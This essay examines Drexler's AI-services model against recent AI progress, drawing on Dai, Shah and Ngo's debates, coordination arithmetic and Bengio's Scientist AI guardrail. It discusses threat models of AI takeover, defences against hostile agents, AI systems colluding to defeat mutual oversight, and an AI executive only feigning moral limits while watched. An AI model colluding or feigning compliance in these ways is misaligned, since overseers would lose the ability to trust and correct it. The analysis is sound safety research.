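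Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post about measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work that Claude led. Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading, and outsiders can't easily check the result.

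Neither figure measures how much faster the research became. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old pace, research would be about 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The real speedup could be larger, since Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, since people have to supervise it and experiments take time to run.

The figures fit Drexler's picture of gradual automation, in which people hand over the research one part at a time and keep setting the direction. They fit his picture of the tools much less well. Claude is a general model that can plan and carry out long tasks in many fields, and it was already available when people still led most of the research at Anthropic. If a system of that kind counts as a general agent, then general agents came before automated research and Drexler had the order wrong.

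The forecast could still be right if it is about unified agents, which pursue a goal of their own from one task to the next. Time horizons can't show whether it is right, because they measure how long a task a model can complete and not what the model would do afterwards. A model that finishes a 16-hour assignment and stops is closer to a service than to a unified agent.

The difference between AI services and a unified agent has become much easier to remove than Drexler expected in 2019. A user can now give a general model a standing objective, a memory that persists between tasks and permission to start new work. These additions may not yet make a competent or reliable unified agent, but they don't require the user to develop any new abilities for the model.

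## What can still go wrong in a world of AI services

Even if developers build bounded services, and no group of these services starts to behave like an agent, people could still use them to do harm or to build a dangerous agent. Drexler's 2019 report has a chapter on these risks, and he acknowledges in its title that they are "ample".

### Harm from services that work

A service does the task its client sets, so it can help people who want to do harm, such as poisoners, as readily as it helps anyone else. Drexler expects advanced services to give bad actors new abilities, including some that nobody has imagined. He also expects services to help detect and stop these people, but doesn't claim that the two effects would balance.

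Drexler recommends giving each service only the information it needs, but this safety measure could make misuse harder to notice. A poisoner could ask one service for a supplier, another for a way to purify a chemical, and a third for a plan of a building's ventilation, and none of them would have enough information to detect the plot.

AI services can also cause harm without anyone acting maliciously. A cheap translation service, for example, benefits readers but puts translators out of work, and both groups have legitimate interests. Drexler expects similar conflicts over privacy, business and military security. He regards them as political, legal and economic questions, which better engineering would not settle.

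Drexler also worries about services that people enjoy but that are bad for them. Companies already use AI to make games more addictive and to choose messages for their appeal, whether or not they are true. A model of human approval would offer little protection, because the people being harmed approve of the services. He calls the resulting questions of values and policy potentially intractable.

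The last danger is that services make unified agents easier to build. Drexler argues that if safe development is nearly as fast as unsafe development, anyone who chooses the unsafe kind is best regarded as a bad actor. Wei Dai, who had questioned whether a few connected services would stay safe, thought this framing would give developers an excuse. They could reason that services will cover every task anyway, and that how people use them is someone else's problem. Dai preferred to ask how to design the whole system of people and AI to minimize total risk, including harm from well-meaning people whose circumstances change faster than their judgement can adapt.

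### Unopposed preparation

Drexler proposes having defences ready before anyone builds a dangerous agent. In Bostrom's scenarios, an agent takes over because its abilities exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined. An equally capable agent would have no such advantage in a world that already had superhuman services for strategy, engineering and computer security.

Drexler outlines four steps:

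1. Services compete in simulations, some designing attacks and others designing defences. The simulated physics favours the attackers, and the defenders have far more resources.
2. Defenders deploy the successful designs, with resources to spare, before a real threat appears.
3. Surveillance establishes an upper limit on the physical capabilities of anyone who might be hostile.
4. Security services block threats by physical means, with a wide margin of safety.

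The aim is security that holds regardless of what a hostile agent wants, so nobody has to work out how to give an agent the right goals. Drexler points out that some operating systems already have mathematical proofs of security. Such proofs are strong evidence that the software they cover is secure, but they don't stop an attacker from bribing an employee.

All this takes time, and Drexler assumes a period of "unopposed preparation". Dai asked where that period would come from. Drexler had argued that very capable services can precede agents, but his plan works only if the services arrive well before agents do. Dai saw no reason why someone wouldn't connect services into an agent, or use services to design one, as soon as possible. The chance to take over the world before the defences were ready would be a powerful motive.

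Rohin Shah offered two replies. He thought Drexler would say that building an agent would bring little benefit, because services could already do anything it could, though Shah himself expected unified agents to work better. Shah's own reply was that long-term planning might come late, because the methods of 2019 produced systems that optimised over limited periods and it was unclear how to get them to plan much further ahead.

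Dai was not persuaded by either. Dai argued that if an agent were no more capable than the existing services, the police and armed forces could handle it as they would handle people using those services, and Drexler would not need a special plan. Dai also noted that Drexler's own model includes services that advise on strategy, so long-term planning ability would arrive with the services. Shah agreed that this was an important crux.

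The two sides need different answers to the following questions.

| Question | Drexler's plan needs | Dai's objection needs |
|---|---|---|
| When could someone build a dangerous agent? | Long after services can design defences | At about the same time |
| What would the builder gain? | Too little to justify the effort and risk | Possibly a decisive lead |
| How long would defences take? | Less than the gap between services and agents | More than that gap |
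| Who would win a conflict? | The side with more resources | An attacker who moves early |

The problem in the first row now looks more serious for Drexler's proposal than it did in 2019, because general models have made an agent much easier to assemble. Such an agent may still plan badly over long periods, which would leave some time to prepare.

Dai's point about policing also suggests that people could oppose the preparation of Drexler's defences. Drexler intends the defences to work against hostile people as well as hostile agents, and hostile people would have access to services from the start. Preparation would be unopposed only if everyone with the best services wanted the defences or could not interfere.

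The risk therefore depends heavily on how many organisations have such services. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an independent 2% chance per year of building a dangerous agent. The table shows the chance that none of them builds one before the defences are ready.

| Organisations | Defences take 1 year | Defences take 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 60% |
| 50 | 36% | 0.6% |

Drexler's model allows either centralised or dispersed development. He notes that centralisation could make control easier, while dividing complementary abilities among organisations could make them more interdependent and more open to each other.

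Centralisation has its own dangers. One critic imagined that the United States might discover much better hardware for running neural networks and keep it secret, and could then use its AI services against other countries with little fear of retaliation. The critic also warned that even equally matched countries might attack if their services advised that whoever struck first would win.

Worldwide surveillance and enforcement would also give enormous power to whoever set the rules. Drexler calls for impartial security services but acknowledges that his brief analysis leaves open what political order would keep them impartial.

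### Which services come first

Even without agents, the order in which services arrive could determine whether the world gets safer. Dai argued that many services that raise risk require only narrow technical problem-solving, while many that lower it require broad judgement. If so, the dangerous services would tend to arrive first.

A service that designs toxic molecules can learn from measurements of toxicity, but one that predicts how a new technology will disrupt society has few past cases to learn from, and those cases differ in important ways. Dai thought that such predictions might require a general-purpose reasoner. But such a reasoner would already have helped people invent many other risky technologies, and it could replace so many narrow services that Drexler's model might no longer apply.

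Shah was more hopeful. Developers already need services for testing and monitoring, and he thought they could add others that look for people's blind spots or check whether a plan closes off future options. When Dai asked how anyone would build these, Shah said he had no detailed answer and was extrapolating from the general trend of AI systems performing steadily more complex tasks.

Dai's generalisation has exceptions. Checking a mathematical proof that a program is secure and looking for a known virus in a water sample are both narrow tasks. Shah pointed out that automated systems already monitor for some kinds of rule-breaking. Defence can therefore keep up where people can define the harm precisely, but it is likely to lag where they disagree about what counts as harm, as they do with addictive services.

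The attack on Hugging Face fits Dai's concern, since OpenAI's agents had the skill to carry it out while the company's staff had missed the warning signs. One incident can't establish that technical skill generally develops before the judgement needed to supervise it, but it does show that this can happen.

Dai concluded that nobody should promote AI services as the safer path until researchers understood this order better. He thought unified agents would be very unsafe by default, but that research on their goals might eventually make them safe. He thought services might be fairly unsafe and hard to improve, because their safety depends on so many separate developments.

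### Who makes the decisions

Drexler's plan also relies on people to keep control of the important decisions. He accepts that competition will push people out of tactical decisions, because a missile-defence system or trading program that waited for human approval would lose to one that didn't.

Drexler argues that quality matters more than speed in strategic decisions. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. People can also decide in advance how systems should respond to an emergency. American nuclear strategy, for example, provides for swift retaliation, but planners revised it over decades. In an unforeseen crisis, a leader could still choose quickly from a list of good options.

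But tactical systems can have strategic effects before anyone has time to make a decision. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices fell by almost a tenth and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Fast trading programs contributed to the fall, though some observers also credit them with the recovery. If two countries' automated defences reacted to each other in the same way, the damage might be permanent.

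Ngo expects companies to hand strategy over to AI as well, and describes chief executives as the people most like maximisers. They have clear measures of success and a very wide range of actions, and they must deal with events no one planned for, such as a hurricane hitting a factory. If an AI system did this job well, people might be unable to tell whether it accepted moral limits or was only complying while public opinion required it.

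Shah agreed that an AI chief executive would be risky, but thought it would still differ from a system that literally maximised a long-term goal. People have considerable control over chief executives today. He also expected people to stay involved in nearly all important decisions at least until AI had helped solve problems such as cancer, climate change and global poverty. His main reason was that people are cautious about giving up control.

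People may become less cautious if an AI's advice is usually good. Suppose an AI adviser makes one disastrous recommendation in 10,000, and human reviewers catch half of them. A company that drops the review doubles its risk, but if it acts on 100 recommendations a year, it will go a century between disasters on average. Its competitors would notice the time it saved long before a disaster showed them the danger.

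### Why restraint requires coordination

Developers need no further reason to avoid building unified agents if Drexler is right that such agents offer no compelling value. But if they are profitable, a developer can gain by building one even when everyone else loses.

Let g be a developer's annual gain from switching to agents, p the added annual probability of a catastrophe, C its total cost, and s the share of that cost the developer would bear. A developer that considers only its own interests switches if

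$$g > s\,p\,C$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer would gain $10 billion a year by switching from services to a powerful agent, and that the switch would add 0.1% to the yearly probability of a catastrophe costing $100 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $100 billion a year, but a developer that bears 1% of it loses only $1 billion, less than it gains, so it switches. Liability or regulation could change this calculation, but a developer in another country might escape both, and a single powerful agent could be enough to cause the catastrophe.

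Ngo thought there was unlikely to be enough coordination to control later agents, partly because people would probably conclude that the warnings about AI had been wrong if services spread without a disaster. Shah guessed there was perhaps a 5% chance of having both powerful services and that much coordination, but stressed that he had made the number up.

Ngo and Shah drew different lessons for research. Ngo calculated that if agents are ten times as dangerous as services, they are the greater threat whenever the chance that someone eventually builds them is above 10%. Shah accepted the arithmetic but replied that work on services could also reduce the threat from agents, because if services come first, people could use them to prevent or contain agents.

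Others would rather slow AI down. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence, but hopes the delay would give the world time to prepare. About 1,300 employees of leading Western AI companies have also asked the US government to help pace AI progress, which suggests that many developers don't expect to manage the pace alone.

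### Drexler's case for cooperation

Drexler's recent essays are largely about how rival countries might come to cooperate. In *Rethinking Our Options*, updated in June 2025, he treats a shared understanding of what AI makes possible as essential. Without it, he fears, countries will pursue goals that made sense only when wealth was scarce and security depended on offensive weapons.

He argues partly that abundance reduces the reward for winning. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* assumes that the value of resources grows with their logarithm, so each doubling is worth the same. Suppose two countries each have half of today's resources, and AI could multiply the total by a thousand. A country that kept its half would gain ln 1,000, or about 6.9 units of value. One that seized 90% would gain about 7.5. If failure left the country with only what it has today, trying would be worthwhile only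 if the chance of failure were below 8%. A country that valued resources in direct proportion to their amount would accept a chance of failure of up to 44%.

In May 2025, Drexler argued in the same series, *AI Prospects*, that uncertainty about AI and its military uses also favours cooperation. No country can be confident of winning an arms race, because it can't know what its rivals have developed in secret or how a conflict between AI systems would end. *how and why to read drexler on ai* calls this approach "strategic judo", since the aim is to turn each side's own interests towards a shared outcome.

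Governments may care more about being stronger than their rivals than about how much they have, and Drexler grants that abundance alone doesn't provide security. He therefore proposes "structured transparency", letting rivals verify specific facts without revealing everything else. For example, inspectors might learn whether a data centre was training a model above an agreed size, but not how the model worked. Software could filter their questions, redact the answers and require permission from several parties. With such checks, countries could deploy defensive systems together, quickly enough to make attacking pointless.

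Advanced AI would have to do much of the design work for these systems. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (January 2025), Drexler argued that people could use AI for this work without having to trust it. He reasoned, as he does for other services, that the AI systems would compete with and criticise each other. This argument depends on the systems not colluding.

Drexler doesn't expect governments to agree to all this now. Analysts would prepare plans that leaders could adopt when a crisis discredited the existing policy. Military competition might continue in the meantime, and he thinks it could help. *Coercive Cooperation*, published in May 2025, proposes using strategic pressure to overcome the barriers to a mutually beneficial agreement rather than to force concessions. Drexler distinguishes warnings, which describe what will happen if rivals keep competing, from threats, which promise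 punishment.

This plan needs much less initial agreement than the 2019 plan, but it leaves less time to prepare. Defences that countries start building only after a crisis may come too late if capable agents already exist. A rival may also be unable to tell whether forces were built for bargaining or for attack, and may respond by building more of its own.

### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed another non-agentic design, "Scientist AI", in 2025. It would explain the world and answer questions, but have no goals in the world and take no actions. One part would generate theories that fit the data and estimate how likely each was to be true. The other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. For example, if someone asked whether a drug would shrink a tumour, it would give a probability that took into account the theories' different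 predictions.

A system that only answers questions is more restricted than CAIS, in which a service can drive a car or manage a factory. It would also leave much of the profit from agents to competitors. To address this, Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI not only for research but also as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acted, the guardrail would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if it was too high. Developers could then keep many of the benefits of agents.

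The guardrail would have to predict harm accurately even for actions that a more capable agent had found. It would also have to limit the total risk over many actions. Suppose it allowed any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, and an agent took 1,000 actions a day. If each action's risk was just under the limit and the risks were independent, the chance of a disaster within a year would be about 31%.

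Somebody would also have to install the guardrail, so the coordination problem remains, though it may be smaller. In the earlier example, giving up agents would cost the developer $10 billion a year. A guardrail that removed 90% of the added risk would save the developer $0.9 billion in expected losses, so it would voluntarily install one that cost $0.5 billion. It would install one that cost $2 billion only if the law required it or made the developer liable for more of the harm, even though the guardrail would reduce the world's expected losses by $90 billion.
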